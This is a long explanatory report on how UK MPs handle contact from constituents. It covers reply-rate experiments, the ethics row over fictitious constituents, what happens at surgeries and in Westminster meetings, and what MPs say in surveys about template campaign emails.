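Schakel and colleagues scored each email from 0 to 4, with one point each for a reply, a quick reply, a long reply and an answer to the question. Across the three countries, constituents who said they supported the legislator's party were about six percentage points more likely to get a reply than those who didn't mention a party. Lawyers had a similar advantage over cleaners. Ethnicity and gender made no clear difference overall.

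The class gap was largest in Britain, where lawyers scored about 0.3 points more than cleaners and the average score was only 1.07. Supporting the MP's party also seemed to help in Britain, but the British data alone could not rule out chance. Both advantages were mostly in whether a reply came and how soon, and there was much weaker evidence that lawyers or party supporters got better answers.

The class result also depends on how many of the offices that asked for an address would have gone on to answer. Lawyers would still have a clear advantage if all of them had, but the gap would no longer be statistically significant if none had. The researchers think the first assumption is more plausible, and they are probably right, since an office that asks for an address has at least shown some interest in replying. But with so many unfinished exchanges, the size of any class bias in Britain is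 uncertain.

Bolet and Campbell found that MPs born near their constituencies treated everyone much the same, whereas MPs from further away were more responsive to supporters of their own party and to women. For party supporters, the predicted reply rate rose from 69% among the most local MPs to 82% among the least local. Bolet and Campbell suggest that MPs without local roots look for other connections with voters.

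The party result met only a loose standard of statistical significance, and the researchers had labelled the analysis exploratory in advance. When researchers divide one set of emails by MPs' birthplaces as well as senders' gender, class, ethnicity and party, some differences are likely to appear by chance. The result isn't a good reason for a constituent to write differently to an MP who was born elsewhere.

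The small advantage for party supporters is consistent with the null result in the experiment with real constituents. An MP who reads "I support your party" can infer that the writer is likely to vote for them. An opinion on student finance is a much weaker clue, because plenty of people disagree with their own party about something.

### What WriteToThem's users report

WriteToThem has much more data on replies to real messages. Two to three weeks after people write through the site, it asks them whether they have heard back. In 2015–16, the latest year with available figures, 24,906 of the 50,175 users who answered about MPs (50%) said they had. The rate was 56% for members of the Scottish Parliament, 51% for local councillors and 28% for members of the House of Lords, who have no constituents.

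mySociety once turned these surveys into league tables of individual MPs, as it explained in Democratic Audit's *Evidence from Scotland and Wales* (2018). They are better suited to a rough national average, and even that is uncertain. The survey has no answer for 44% of the messages that people sent to MPs that year. If none of the missing users had got a reply, the true rate would be 28%, and if all of them had, it would be 72%.

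The 50% also combines casework with policy correspondence, and users decide for themselves what counts as a response. Some may have said yes after an automatic acknowledgement, or said no and then received a letter the following week. The 50% therefore does not confirm the 46% from the experiment with real constituents, although the numbers are close.

### Why the reply rates differ so much

| Source | Who wrote | About what | What counted | Rate |
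|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habel and Birch | Invented constituents | Help with a problem | Any reply | 91% |
| Bischof and colleagues | Real constituents, with addresses | Nine policy issues | Substantive reply | 46% |
| Campbell and Bolet | Invented constituents, without addresses | Pandemic policy | Substantive reply | 21% |
| WriteToThem | Real users of the site | Casework and policy | Whatever the user considered a reply | 50% |

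Requests for the sender's address probably explain most of the gap between 46% and 21%. In the 2020 experiment, more than half the emails got only a reply asking for an address. If half of those requests had led to a substantive reply, the rate would have been 48%, close to the 46% in the experiment with real constituents. The pandemic may also have lowered the 2020 rate, because MPs' staff were dealing with urgent cases.

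Bolet and Campbell suggest that the 91% is higher because Habel and Birch asked for help rather than an opinion, and American research has found that legislators prefer providing services to discussing policy. This explanation is reasonable, since British offices also put casework first, but the 91% may also be higher because it counts replies of any quality. No published UK experiment has sent MPs both casework and policy emails under the same conditions, which would be needed to measure the difference.

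Using a fictitious sender could raise or lower the reply rate. An office that suspects a letter is fake might ignore it, or might take extra care with the answer in case somebody is checking. Bischof and colleagues give this as a practical reason to use real people, in addition to the ethical one.

PoliticsHome's columnist was surprised that only 46% of the emails got a substantive reply, and wondered whether some MPs had mistaken the fairly short emails for a campaign. The volunteers did send standard letters, but each MP received at most ten over a month, on a variety of subjects. The 46% therefore doesn't measure how often MPs reply to a template email that arrives in hundreds of copies, or to a detailed letter about the constituent's own experience, and none of these experiments compared the two.

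The figures may also be out of date. The columnist, who had recently been writing to MPs, was confident that nearly all of them now send holding replies. This is plausible, since automatic acknowledgements take little effort, but holding replies are weak evidence of how many constituents eventually get an answer.

### The row over fake constituents

MPs learned about the 2020 experiment from the researchers. The ethics committee at King's College London had rejected the original application and wanted MPs to be told about the study beforehand and given the chance to opt out. The researchers objected that MPs who opted out might differ from those who stayed, and that those who stayed would be watching for fake emails. As a compromise, the researchers and the committee agreed that the team would explain everything afterwards and let MPs withdraw their data.

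MPs responded to the explanation by complaining that academics had deceived them and wasted their staff's time during a pandemic. Some doubted that the method could produce anything useful. One wrote, "You have brought shame on your university", though another thought the study "perfectly reasonable". The Speaker of the Commons claimed that the experiment might be a contempt of the House, meaning an obstruction of Parliament or its members in their work.

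Rosie Campbell, who led the British study, publicly apologised for its effect on MPs' staff. She and Bolet also regretted the timing, but they still defend the method and think researchers should not need politicians' consent to use it. Their main procedural regret is treating the explanatory email as routine paperwork. In hindsight, they thought the email had lost them as many participants as a warning in advance would have, and had also guaranteed a public row. They advise that the senior researcher send all such emails, because junior colleagues received some of the angry replies.

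The row damaged both the evidence and relations with MPs. A quarter of MPs withdrew, and nobody can check whether they were worse at replying than the rest. In two earlier British experiments with invented constituents, including Habel and Birch's, the researchers did not have to tell MPs afterwards, and neither experiment caused a public dispute. A planned Danish part of the 2020 study never went ahead because the university there required politicians to opt in.

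Bischof and colleagues want ethics committees and journals to demand a much stronger justification for fake identities. Their fieldwork, which took place before the row, shows that an experiment with real constituents is possible. It still involved some deception, since the MPs did not know they were taking part, but the people and opinions were genuine, so any time staff spent on replies went to real constituents.

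Real volunteers are less practical for studying discrimination. Campbell and Bolet calculated that they would have needed 1,300 people, two in every constituency, and would have had to ask many of them to pretend to be someone else. Using only the volunteers' true characteristics would have required an even bigger sample and more emails to MPs. If fake constituents become unacceptable, researchers can still test how MPs respond to different opinions, but they may learn less about whether MPs treat cleaners worse than lawyers.

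The public seems more relaxed about experiments on MPs than MPs are. *Using citizen voice to evaluate experiments on politicians*, a survey experiment, found that UK citizens strongly approved of such studies and that the use of fake identities did not reduce their support. That may help researchers make their case to an ethics committee, but it will do little to reassure caseworkers who learn that a constituent they answered did not exist.

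### What a personal reply does for the constituent

*One moment, please* (Soo, Weinberg and Dommett, 2020) tested how constituents react to different replies from their MP. In this vignette experiment, 1,500 members of the UK public read short invented scenarios, imagined contacting their MP, and said how they would feel.

Each participant read four scenarios: a letter about plastic waste, an email about homelessness, a social media message about train fares and a face-to-face conversation about NHS waiting times. The researchers randomly varied how long the MP took to respond and what kind of response it was. Participants then rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10. These are the averages for the email:

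| Kind of reply | After 1–2 days | After 2 weeks | After more than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic acknowledgement | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Personalised reply | 7.3 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Request for more details and invitation to discuss | 7.2 | 7.3 | 6.6 |

People were far happier with a personal reply that took over a month than with an automatic one the next day. The pattern was similar for letters and social media, and it held for people on the left and the right. Willingness to write again rose less, by at most about one point on a five-point scale.

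The effect was large partly because the personalised reply was worded so generously. In the plastic waste scenario, the MP addressed the constituent by name, engaged with everything she had written and promised to campaign harder on the issue, which an MP who disagreed with her couldn't honestly promise. But the invitation to discuss the matter was nearly as popular and promised no action, so participants were probably responding to the attention as well as the promise.

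The experiment also didn't test the standard reply that many campaign supporters get. Its automatic message only acknowledged the letter and said that constituents' opinions were important. The results are therefore a good argument against sending only a holding reply, but an office can't use them to estimate how much it would gain by rewriting a clear standard reply for each constituent. They also measure how people expected to feel rather than what they did afterwards.

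Personalising the response made much less difference in the face-to-face scenario, raising satisfaction by one to three points, mainly because participants were already fairly satisfied with the automatic version. Meeting an MP may be rewarding in itself, but this was also the only scenario about the NHS, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the meeting from the effect of the subject.

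## What happens when a constituent brings a policy question to a surgery?

A constituent who books a surgery appointment to talk about policy will probably get 10 to 20 minutes with her MP while a caseworker takes notes. Most other visitors will bring casework, and the MP may expect her to do the same. In Hogan Lovells' *Mind the gap* (2023), a study led by law firms, only 19 of 276 surgery appointments concerned national or party policy.

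### From booking to follow-up

Constituents usually book by phone, email or online form, and staff check their addresses, as they do with letters. w4mp's *Preparing for a Constituency Surgery* suggests looking up the postcode online and keeping slips with neighbouring MPs' contact details for people who have come to the wrong MP.

Staff also want to know about the problem. *Advice surgeries*, by the Labour MP Fleur Anderson, lists a name, postal address, phone number and any reference numbers as the details to provide. In 2023 the Conservative MP Nusrat Ghani also asked what the constituent had already done to solve the problem. These questions don't suit a constituent who wants a change in the law, but she can use the form to state the subject and her request, which gives staff a chance to brief the MP.

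Appointments are short and can be hard to get. When he was the Conservative MP for Woking, Jonathan Lord offered 20-minute appointments on a first-come, first-served basis and warned in *Advice Surgeries* that demand was always very high. The MP may not be there. One MP told the Hogan Lovells researchers that caseworkers ran a surgery every week and the MP joined once a month. It's worth asking when booking whether the MP will attend, because a caseworker can't commit the MP to a position.

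When the MP does attend, a caseworker usually sits in. In Cherwell's *Inside an MP’s constituency surgery*, a student journalist describes watching Anneliese Dodds, the Labour MP for Oxford East, meet constituents in a community centre. Dodds listened and gave advice while a member of her team recorded the details of each case. She was frank about the limits of her influence. For example, she could check that the housing authorities were handling a case properly, but couldn't move anyone up a priority list.

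At the end of each appointment, Lord told constituents what he would do next. UK Parliament suggests that constituents with a policy question ask their MP to speak at an event, pledge support for a campaign or write to the local media, in addition to writing to a minister or taking action in the Commons. The MP may refuse, particularly if the request conflicts with party policy or the interests of other local people. The House of Commons Library's *A guide to casework* points out that an MP may have heard only one side of the story, which is a good reason not to promise anything on the spot.

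A policy request may go to a researcher who wasn't in the room and has only the caseworker's notes. The constituent can reduce the risk of a misunderstanding by emailing the office afterwards to repeat her request and what the MP agreed to do. UK Parliament's *Contact your MP* recommends writing to MPs because it leaves a record. It also suggests phoning or booking a surgery appointment if an MP hasn't answered a letter after about two weeks, so someone who has had only a holding reply needn't worry about jumping the queue.

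### What recordings from one office show

The most detailed evidence of what people say at surgeries comes from *Citizens getting help*, Emily Hofstetter's 2016 doctoral thesis at Loughborough University. Hofstetter approached 366 politicians' offices in Britain and Canada. Two agreed to let her record, but one dropped out. The remaining office belonged to an MP in England whose party was in government. She recorded 58 phone calls and 25 surgery meetings, totalling 12.5 hours.

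This MP held surgeries about once a fortnight, typically with eight appointments. Staff told constituents to expect 15 minutes but were flexible, and the 25 meetings, recorded over seven hours, averaged about 17 minutes each. Six meetings were mainly about the local council, six about other organisations such as employers and businesses, four about benefits, four about disputes with neighbours, three about immigration and two about other subjects.

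The MP or caseworker usually opened with "How can I help?" Constituents usually answered with the story of their problem rather than a request, sometimes talking for up to ten minutes, and described what they had already tried. One man began with a medical assessment 18 months earlier that had found him fit for work. He said his own doctor had laughed at the result, his appeal kept being delayed and his benefits had stopped. He never asked the MP to do anything, but the MP offered to contact the tribunal service.

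Hofstetter argues that telling a story makes sense when constituents don't know what an MP's office can do. They show that the problem is serious and that they have acted reasonably, then leave the staff to suggest a remedy. Staff typically began with a tentative offer ("I can" or "do you want"), then later confirmed it with "I will". Staff never explained the office's services unless asked.

When a constituent describes a delayed appeal, staff know whom to call. A constituent who spends ten minutes explaining why advanced AI worries her may get only sympathy, because there is no obvious next step. She would do better to start with a request, such as asking the MP to write to the technology secretary about independent safety tests, and then give her reasons.

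None of the constituents Hofstetter recorded made it clear that they had come specifically to discuss policy, although one woman came partly to describe how changes to disability benefits had affected her. Politics came up in passing, usually when someone was complaining about a personal problem, and constituents were careful not to blame the MP. The wife of a man who had lost his benefits mentioned, with some nervous laughter, that her pension had "been moved", but she didn't say that the MP's own party had raised the pension age. The MP talked about a "big black hole" in the public finances and "difficult choices", and the conversation soon returned to her husband's appeal. Constituents were more direct when they had praise to give, and one man called the MP's party leader an "absolute gem".

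The MP was more direct about politics, usually to show that the government was already dealing with the problem. Two constituents whose mother had suffered serious neglect in a care home complained to him about untrained staff. He told them that a bill on care was returning to the Commons the following week, and they accepted this and moved on. If they had come with a view on a particular clause, they could have asked how he would vote on it.

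The MP could also turn a policy point back into casework. One man had missed a call from the immigration authorities about a relative's visa and had no way of ringing them back. He suggested it was perhaps worth "making a point" about this, since other people would have the same trouble. The MP replied that the office would explain what had happened in his case. This helped the man, but not anyone else who missed a call. If he wanted the MP to take up the wider issue, he would have needed to ask separately.

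Hofstetter's recordings are better evidence of how people behave at surgeries than recollections, but they come from one unusually willing office more than a decade ago. An opposition MP would have less reason to defend the government and might welcome a complaint about it. Because nobody came solely to discuss policy, the recordings can't show how this MP would have treated someone who did.

### How many people come about policy

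Hogan Lovells and three other law firms worked with LawWorks, a charity that promotes free legal help, to find out how often people take legal problems to their MPs. Between October 2022 and March 2023, volunteers attended 37 surgeries in London, Birmingham, Greater Manchester, Durham, Cambridgeshire, Oxford, Reading and Newbury. The detailed results cover 276 of the 279 appointments they observed.

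| Subject | Appointments |
|---|---|
| Legal problem | 206 (75%) |
| No legal problem | 70 (25%) |
| *of which* national or party policy | 19 |
| *of which* local issues, such as public spaces | 11 |
| *of which* other personal problems | 45 |

The last three rows add up to 75 rather than 70, presumably because some visitors raised more than one subject. Policy came up in about 7% of appointments, or roughly one appointment every two surgeries. Housing was an issue in 95 of the legal cases and immigration in 33. Only 27 of the 206 people with a legal problem said they had instructed a lawyer.

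An earlier study by the same firm found an even higher proportion of legal problems. James Sandbach reports that volunteers observed 325 appointments with 21 London MPs in late 2016 and classed 89% of the issues as legal. They counted a problem as legal if it might have a legal remedy, however weak the case. The difference between the two percentages isn't reliable evidence of a trend, because the 2022–23 study covered different areas and MPs had changed how they ran surgeries.

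The 7% is also only a rough guide to how often policy comes up. It may leave out some people who mentioned policy, since a tenant who complained about her damp flat and then about housing law would probably have been counted as a legal case. But the researchers excluded housing-only surgeries, and including them would have lowered the figure. Most of the MPs they approached declined or didn't reply, and nobody knows whether those MPs see more policy visitors.

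### Should a policy question take up a surgery slot?

The case against taking a policy question to a surgery is that some people need the appointment more. w4mp describes a surgery appointment as often a last resort after months of frustration, and Dodds told *Cherwell* that people had come to her in desperation with bin bags full of letters from the council. The office Hofstetter studied had eight appointments a fortnight, which is about 200 a year, or one for every 350 people in an average constituency. Someone who wants to discuss AI regulation can do so by email, but a person who struggles with written English may need to go through the paperwork with somebody in person.

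But people with casework don't always need an appointment either. According to w4mp, offices treat a case the same way whether it arrives by phone, email, post or surgery, and Lord tried to take up urgent cases without an appointment. Michael Ellis, a Conservative MP until 2024, wrote that casework was almost always faster to deal with by email or letter. So a policy visitor may delay someone's meeting without delaying the help they get. No one has measured how often this happens. At one policy visitor every two surgeries, the effect is probably small, but a campaign that told eight supporters to book separately could fill a surgery.

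There is also a good argument for discussing policy at surgeries. Ellis used his to learn what constituents thought about national issues, and heard from students about education policy and from others about Brexit. Dodds said that people did come to criticise her votes and that these were often "really good discussions", while the more hostile comments tended to come by email or social media. MPs often say they prefer face-to-face contact, and one advantage of a conversation over a letter is that the MP can ask questions. If a constituent says that AI companies need tighter rules, her MP can ask which rules, what they would cost local firms and whether her neighbours agree.

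People who raise policy with their MP, in person or in writing, may not be typical of the constituency. But an MP who heard only about casework would also get a distorted picture, and Lilly reports that growing casework is already keeping MPs from their other roles. On balance, a constituent with a clear request and a good reason to talk in person can reasonably book a surgery appointment. Several people from the same campaign would do better to ask for a joint meeting.

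Constituents can meet their MP outside a surgery. RSPB's *Emailing your MP*, the bird charity's advice to its supporters, tells them to say whether they want a surgery appointment or a longer meeting, depending on the size of their group. They can also invite the MP to visit a nature reserve.

Some MPs offer other ways to talk, although they don't reserve them for policy. Mary Foy, the Labour MP for Durham, says in *Surgeries & Events* that a video meeting or phone call is generally the quickest way to arrange a discussion with her. She also holds monthly surgeries, coffee mornings and market stalls, where people can raise campaigns. Sadik Al-Hassan's *Get in Touch* lists separate booking routes for advice surgeries and for invitations from organisations, and he also holds informal "Coffee with Sadik" meetings. His website says he doesn't sign early day motions, so campaigners who check it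 first will know to ask for something else.

A video call saves travelling and may be easier to fit into an MP's week in London. A coffee morning does not use up an appointment that someone else could have had, but the constituent may have to share the MP's attention with many other people, and a firm answer may be harder to get.

### How security has changed access

It has become harder for constituents to turn up unannounced. Hogan Lovells found in 2022–23 that many MPs no longer ran traditional drop-in surgeries, and gave the Covid-19 pandemic and the murders of two MPs as reasons. A man murdered Jo Cox in 2016 when she was about to hold a surgery, and in October 2021 another man stabbed Sir David Amess, the Conservative MP for Southend West, to death during one. MPs had also moved more of their contact to phone, email and video. One MP's office took on more than 500 new cases a month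 without holding conventional surgeries.

Some MPs tell people exactly when and where a surgery will be held only after they have booked. Ben Goldsborough's *Local Advice Surgeries* gives the date of his next surgery in South Norfolk, but only people with a confirmed appointment receive full details of the time and location. Checks can also apply to public meetings. Sojan Joseph's *Surgeries* required a full address from anyone registering for a meeting with a water company in September 2026. These rules also help MPs keep places for their own constituents, so security may not be the only reason for them.

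Some MPs still hold drop-in surgeries. John Milne, the Liberal Democrat MP for Horsham, advertised the times and places of "pop-up" surgeries in August 2026, including several in pubs and one at a Tesco (*John Milne's Summer Tour*). He also held "MP Question Time" events in village halls, which people had to book.

The Speaker of the Commons, Lindsay Hoyle, has urged MPs not to turn down the security they are offered and to "think long and hard" about how they meet constituents. In PoliticsHome's *Lindsay Hoyle Urges MPs To Follow Safety Advice Amid Security Fears*, he describes going out with his staff to streets they pick at random, so that nobody knows where he will be. This protects the MP and reaches people who would never book a surgery, but a constituent who wants to ask him about a policy can't plan to meet him this way.

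More security could make MPs harder to meet. The Speaker's Conference, a committee of MPs set up to examine threats to MPs and candidates, acknowledged in its *1st Report* (2025) that many MPs still felt unsafe even though physical security had improved. But it warned that further measures could "fundamentally and undesirably change" how MPs deal with constituents. It preferred to help MPs make better use of existing protection and to reduce the threat itself.

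### Meeting an MP at Westminster

Constituents can also meet their MPs at Parliament when the Commons is sitting, in Central Lobby, the hall between the two chambers. UK Parliament advises making an appointment first. Monday to Thursday is usually best, since MPs tend to be in their constituencies from Friday to Sunday.

Someone without an appointment can fill in a green card to ask the MP to come out to the lobby. Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, advises its supporters to go in through the Cromwell Green entrance, allow up to 20 minutes for security, and fill in the card at the information desk in Central Lobby. Staff there can quickly tell them if the MP isn't in the Commons.

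If the MP is unavailable, the green card still shows that a constituent came. No rule obliges the MP to reply, although Extinction Rebellion says they will have to write to the constituent with their views. A green card is a poor reason to travel a long way, since the MP may be in a committee or a meeting, or away from Westminster, so it works better as a backup. When PauseAI UK, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, organised a visit in June 2026, it asked volunteers to email their MPs for a meeting first and use green cards if they got no reply.

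Large campaigns sometimes organise a mass lobby, where many people arrange to meet their MPs at Parliament on the same day. The Climate Coalition held one on 9 July 2025. Thousands of supporters used WWF's *Get your MP to attend the Mass Lobby* to send their MPs an automated invitation that included the supporter's address. The template email was a way to get a conversation with the MP, in which supporters had to use their own words.

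Visitors to Parliament may bring leaflets on the subject they want to discuss, according to UK Parliament's *Lobbying Parliament*, but they can't protest in Central Lobby, and staff may ask them to cover political slogans on their clothes. At a mass lobby, an MP may have to divide an afternoon among dozens of constituents, so each could get less time than at a surgery. But a mass lobby doesn't take surgery appointments away from people with urgent housing problems, and the MP can see how many local people cared enough to make the journey.

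## What do MPs and their staff say about template emails?

In surveys, MPs rate template emails below most other kinds of contact from constituents. But a large minority say that email campaigns influence them, and in 2006 most of those who answered said identical emails helped them on issues they already supported. The surveys are small and mostly old, and nobody appears to have asked the MPs elected in 2024 the same questions.

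### The 2006 survey

Duane Raymond's *UK MP eCampaigning Survey 2006* (2006) has the most detailed results. Raymond had founded FairSay, a consultancy that advises campaigners, and a large UK charity paid for the survey. MPs learned which charity only after they had finished. Of the 620 MPs who received the invitation, 77 (12%) completed the survey, and they weren't typical of the Commons. The Liberal Democrats' head office encouraged its MPs to take part, and they made up 27% of respondents but only 10% of all MPs. Raymond also expected a survey about email, sent by email, to appeal mainly to MPs who were comfortable online.

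Asked whether it made a difference if a campaigning organisation had clearly orchestrated a letter or email, 49% said it had no effect on their response or their view of the issue, while 22% said it made the issue less important. A quarter said it depended on the issue or the organisation. Only one MP said it made the issue more important.

Raymond then asked about multiple emails with exactly the same text, on an issue the MP already supported. Sixty percent said these helped them work on the issue by letting them demonstrate public support, and 14% said the emails made them less willing to work on it because they showed weak commitment. Each answer included a reason, so MPs who found the emails useful for a different reason had to choose the nearest option or write in their own. A bigger problem is that Raymond didn't ask the same question about issues the MP opposed, so the 60% is evidence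 that template emails can help an MP who already agrees, but doesn't show whether they can persuade one who doesn't.

About half the MPs compared how many messages they got on each issue, but only 16 (21%) used the comparison to estimate how much support each issue had. One pointed out that a large number of messages might reflect real concern or just a well-run campaign.

Raymond also asked which kinds of contact MPs gave the highest and the lowest consideration. They could choose as many as they liked.

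| Kind of contact from constituents | Highest consideration | Lowest consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Personally written emails | 77% | 3% |
| Personally written typed letters | 69% | 3% |
| Petition presented in person | 64% | 3% |
| Phone calls | 53% | 5% |
| Petition sent by post, fax or email | 49% | 6% |
| Pre-written emails | 32% | 45% |
| Pre-written typed letters | 32% | 19% |
| Opinion poll of the constituency | 31% | 18% |

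Personally written emails did far better than pre-written letters, so who wrote the words mattered more than whether they came on paper. But MPs can't have objected only to identical wording, because petitions presented in person did almost as well as personal letters, and everyone who signs a petition signs the same text. MPs also weren't ranking messages mainly by how well they represented local opinion. A well-run poll is the only item on the list that could show what constituents in general think, yet polls were no more likely than pre-written emails to get the highest consideration, though far fewer MPs gave polls the lowest.

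Of the 69 MPs who said whether a campaign had ever changed their mind, 54% said yes, usually a couple of times. Their examples included a total ban on smoking in the workplace and docking dogs' tails. One MP with a mostly suburban constituency had no opinion on tail docking until letters about it arrived, and looked into it partly because the party was allowing a free vote. But the question was about campaigns in general, which include much more than emails, and the MPs were answering from memory.

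These results come from a time when MPs received far fewer emails than they do today. In 2006 about three-quarters of the MPs received ten or fewer campaign emails a day, and a third usually handled constituents' emails themselves. An MP with ten campaign emails can more easily treat them like any other correspondence than an office with hundreds can.

### Surveys from 2011 to about 2022

Five years later, Robert Halfon, then a new Conservative MP, said he was getting 150 to 200 impersonal emails a day, according to Queer Ideas' *A personal letter is worth a hundred impersonal emails* (2011). He doubted that a website that sent an automated email after someone typed in a name and postcode was an effective campaign. Around the same time, MPs on the Public Administration Select Committee complained about blanket emails from charities, according to the Third Sector column *Blanket emails to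 MPs are lazy, wasteful and lack strategy*.

In 2011 the public relations firm Edelman asked 91 members of MPs' staff how effective different ways of contacting their MP were. Alex Hern (2011), in *How to contact an MP 2011-style*, reported that 98% called letters effective, 97% emails from constituents and 95% visits, compared with 41% for Facebook and similar sites and 34% for Twitter. With 91 respondents, the gap between letters and emails is about one person. The question didn't define "effective", and it covered all emails from constituents, so the 97% doesn't show how staff rated template emails in particular. The figure for emails had risen from 86% a year earlier with no obvious cause, which is a good reason not to read much into small differences.

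Edelman also asked what made a policy issue a priority. Based on the results, Hern advised appealing to the economy or showing how the issue affects the MP's local area. A template email with one national text can't show local effects, but the better tools can include them. Macmillan, the cancer charity, added local statistics to its supporters' emails, according to a 2017 article by nfpSynergy, a research consultancy that sells its surveys of MPs to charities.

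For *What Makes a Good Parliamentary Campaign Email?*, Jonathan Harper, a former parliamentary assistant, interviewed parliamentary staff from several parties in about 2016. Nicholas Trower, who worked for the Liberal Democrats, told him that standard messages would get standard responses, but that 600 identical emails about fracking "send a clear message". Edith Bond, who worked for a Conservative MP, was more bothered by emails that asked the MP to prioritise a broad issue without saying what to do about it. Harper suggested asking supporters to add something personal to a prepared text. The Climate Coalition had recently done this by having people write a sentence about what they wanted to protect from climate change.

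In nfpSynergy's 2017 survey, 41% of MPs agreed that email campaigning was an effective way for charities to influence their work, and a third agreed that email campaigns were likely to get them to take action. Some who doubted its effectiveness said they couldn't tell how much the issue mattered to the sender. "It is too easy", one Conservative said. The MPs who were likely to act mentioned specific requests, such as attending a debate or writing to a particular minister. Emails had replaced postcards, and 53% of MPs preferred multiple emails to multiple postcards on the same issue, while 23% disagreed.

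A later nfpSynergy survey, probably from March 2022 (the write-up gives no year but includes contact figures for 2021), asked 100 MPs for their favourite and least favourite campaigning tactics. Generic emails were the most disliked tactic, but only 14 MPs named them, and 6% named bulk email campaigns. Some of the others may also dislike generic emails but have named something they dislike more, such as being stopped by street fundraisers. The most popular quality was relevance to the constituency, which 39% mentioned. Alex Kopsch, who wrote up the results, also reported that MPs thought people who sent generic emails were less engaged with the issue, but that a high volume could demonstrate local support.

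At about the same time, Pro Bono Economics surveyed more than 700 MPs, councillors and civil servants about their dealings with charities. Of the MPs, 69% preferred one-to-one meetings, and 61% said charities could most improve their communications by tailoring them to the MP's area of work. Based on these findings, the Law Family Commission on Civil Society's *Commission calls for changes to how charities engage with policymakers* advised charities to avoid excessive blanket emails.

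In these surveys, it is often unclear whose emails the MPs had in mind. A blanket email can be a charity's own newsletter to 650 MPs or a message that 300 constituents send through the charity's website, but only the second comes from people the MP represents. The Pro Bono Economics questions were about charities' own communications. Kopsch's MPs were discussing charities' tactics in general, which could include both. MPs also group the two together. In evidence published by the House of Commons, a new MP described a "tsunami" of emails from constituents and from thousands of organisations wanting attention. Only the 2006 survey clearly separates identical emails sent by constituents from everything else.

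### The MPs elected in 2024

Researchers have surveyed the current MPs about other things. Civic Future (2025) asked 108 of them, including 72 first elected in 2024, about training. The most popular answer, given by 76%, was that new MPs would most value help with running an office and managing casework. MessageSpace, which sells advertising to people who want to reach MPs, published *Influence & Information* (2026) about how MPs use the media. In 2025 Impact Stack's *Future of digital advocacy event* presented a survey about online campaigning, but the respondents were more than 100 campaigning organisations. A new survey of MPs would also need to ask about emails that a chatbot has reworded, which fit neither of the categories from 2006.

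The best evidence so far is what individual MPs say in public. Tracy Gilbert, a Labour MP first elected in 2024, aims to answer individual emails within 10 days and campaign emails within 28, and warns that bulk correspondence may take longer. Barry Gardiner, a Labour MP since 1997, doesn't answer template emails individually and only publishes a response on his website. Chi Onwurah, another Labour MP, complained in the Commons in November 2025 about an inbox full of "lobbyist spam", as well as messages from Russian and Chinese bots (the exchange is in Westminster Brief's *Technology*).

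An MP who refuses to answer template emails one by one may still take notice of them. Gardiner's website, for example, has separate statements on assisted dying after two stages of the bill. If template emails prompted those statements, the senders got a position that anyone can quote, which a private letter wouldn't have given them.

Keira Roth, who runs the digital agency The Developer Society, interviewed MPs, their staff and senior campaigners in 2026. In her agency's *How lobbying forgot the humans*, she writes that other campaigners she discussed her findings with could not agree on what the volume of emails signals to an MP's office. In its *Baby steps... but I'll take them*, she describes "growing animosity" in MPs' offices towards campaign emails. Roth doesn't say how many people she interviewed, and her agency would benefit if campaign groups redesigned their tools. But her account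 matches the tone of the MPs' own websites.

### How MPs can dislike emails that influence them

The survey results can be consistent if email campaigns affect different MPs differently. An MP who already wants a law on AI safety can use 200 identical emails as evidence when she talks to colleagues or a minister, and it matters little to her that each took a few seconds to send. An MP who opposes the law has no use for the same emails and has to pay someone to answer them. An MP who has never thought about the subject may ask a researcher to look into it, as the suburban MP did with tail docking.

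The percentages may also be consistent because they describe different MPs. In 2006, 49% of MPs said orchestration had no effect on them and 45% gave pre-written emails the lowest consideration, but these groups need not have overlapped. In the later surveys, the 41% who found email campaigning effective may also be different MPs from the 14% who named generic emails as their least favourite tactic.

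An MP can also belong to both groups. An MP who finds template emails tedious may still learn from them that a bill is coming up and that some constituents care about it. The surveys measured liking and influence separately, and a campaign that wants a particular vote should care more about influence. Annoying an MP still matters, however, if the campaign needs the same MP's help again.

MPs have complained for 20 years about emails that ask for the wrong thing, a problem that has little to do with identical text. In 2006, one MP said that nobody had emailed about genocide in Darfur, but many people had asked for support for an early day motion on a bill the MP already publicly backed. In 2017, a Labour MP asked campaigners to stop implying that MPs knew nothing about an issue or had done nothing about it. In 2026, Roth gave the example of a campaign that asks an opposition backbencher to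 stop a bill when the government has a majority of 200. She argues that such requests alienate the MP's office and give supporters false hopes.

A template repeats these mistakes hundreds of times, though a personally written email can make them too, and the campaign could have avoided them by checking each MP's record. Raymond recommended in 2006 that campaigns group MPs by their position on an issue and ask each group for something different. He was a consultant who sold campaign planning, so he stood to gain from this advice, but it follows from his results. For example, a campaign could email an ally to thank her for her support and ask her to speak in a debate, and invite an undecided MP to a briefing.

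### Can MPs' answers be trusted?

Even if the 77 MPs surveyed in 2006 had been a random sample, a figure such as 49% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. A similar figure from the later survey of 100 MPs would have a margin of about nine points. The real uncertainty is larger because MPs chose whether to take part. Those who ignore surveys from campaign consultants may well ignore campaign emails too, in which case the surveys make MPs look more receptive than they are.

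MPs also have reasons to understate or overstate how much template emails influence them. Admitting that the emails work would invite more of them. Many MPs also like to think they decide issues on the merits, and one told Raymond that campaigns would do better to present a good case directly to the MP than to work through people who were easier to influence. Raymond acknowledged that MPs might not want to reveal how much campaigns influenced them. But an MP who says that constituents' emails make no difference sounds arrogant, particularly in a survey for a charity.

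MPs may also not know when template emails have influenced them. If a researcher gets an idea for a Commons question from a batch of template emails and suggests it to the MP, the MP may never find out where it came from. Staff are in a better position to notice this, but they have to process the emails, which gives them their own reason to call template emails a waste of time.

The comparisons between types of contact are more reliable than the overall levels of influence. An MP who wants to seem attentive has a reason to rate both personal and pre-written emails highly, so that bias should largely cancel out when comparing them. The same MPs rated both in 2006, and the gap, 77% against 32%, is much too large to be due to chance. The 41% who called email campaigning effective in 2017 doesn't measure how many MPs have changed a decision because of it.

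### Who are the emails for?

Some critics think template emails are partly a way for organisations to recruit supporters. One is Andrew Watts, who worked for Derek Thomas, the Conservative MP for St Ives until 2024. In *Inside an MP's inbox* (2024), Watts recalls being puzzled that the office got hundreds of identical emails asking for free hospital parking for staff on night shifts, which he says had been NHS policy for a decade. He then read in a guide to charity communications that every email to supporters should contain a "call to action" to keep them engaged, and realised that clicking a button to write to an MP was one such action. Clicking the button also gave the charity the supporter's address, which it could keep for marketing.

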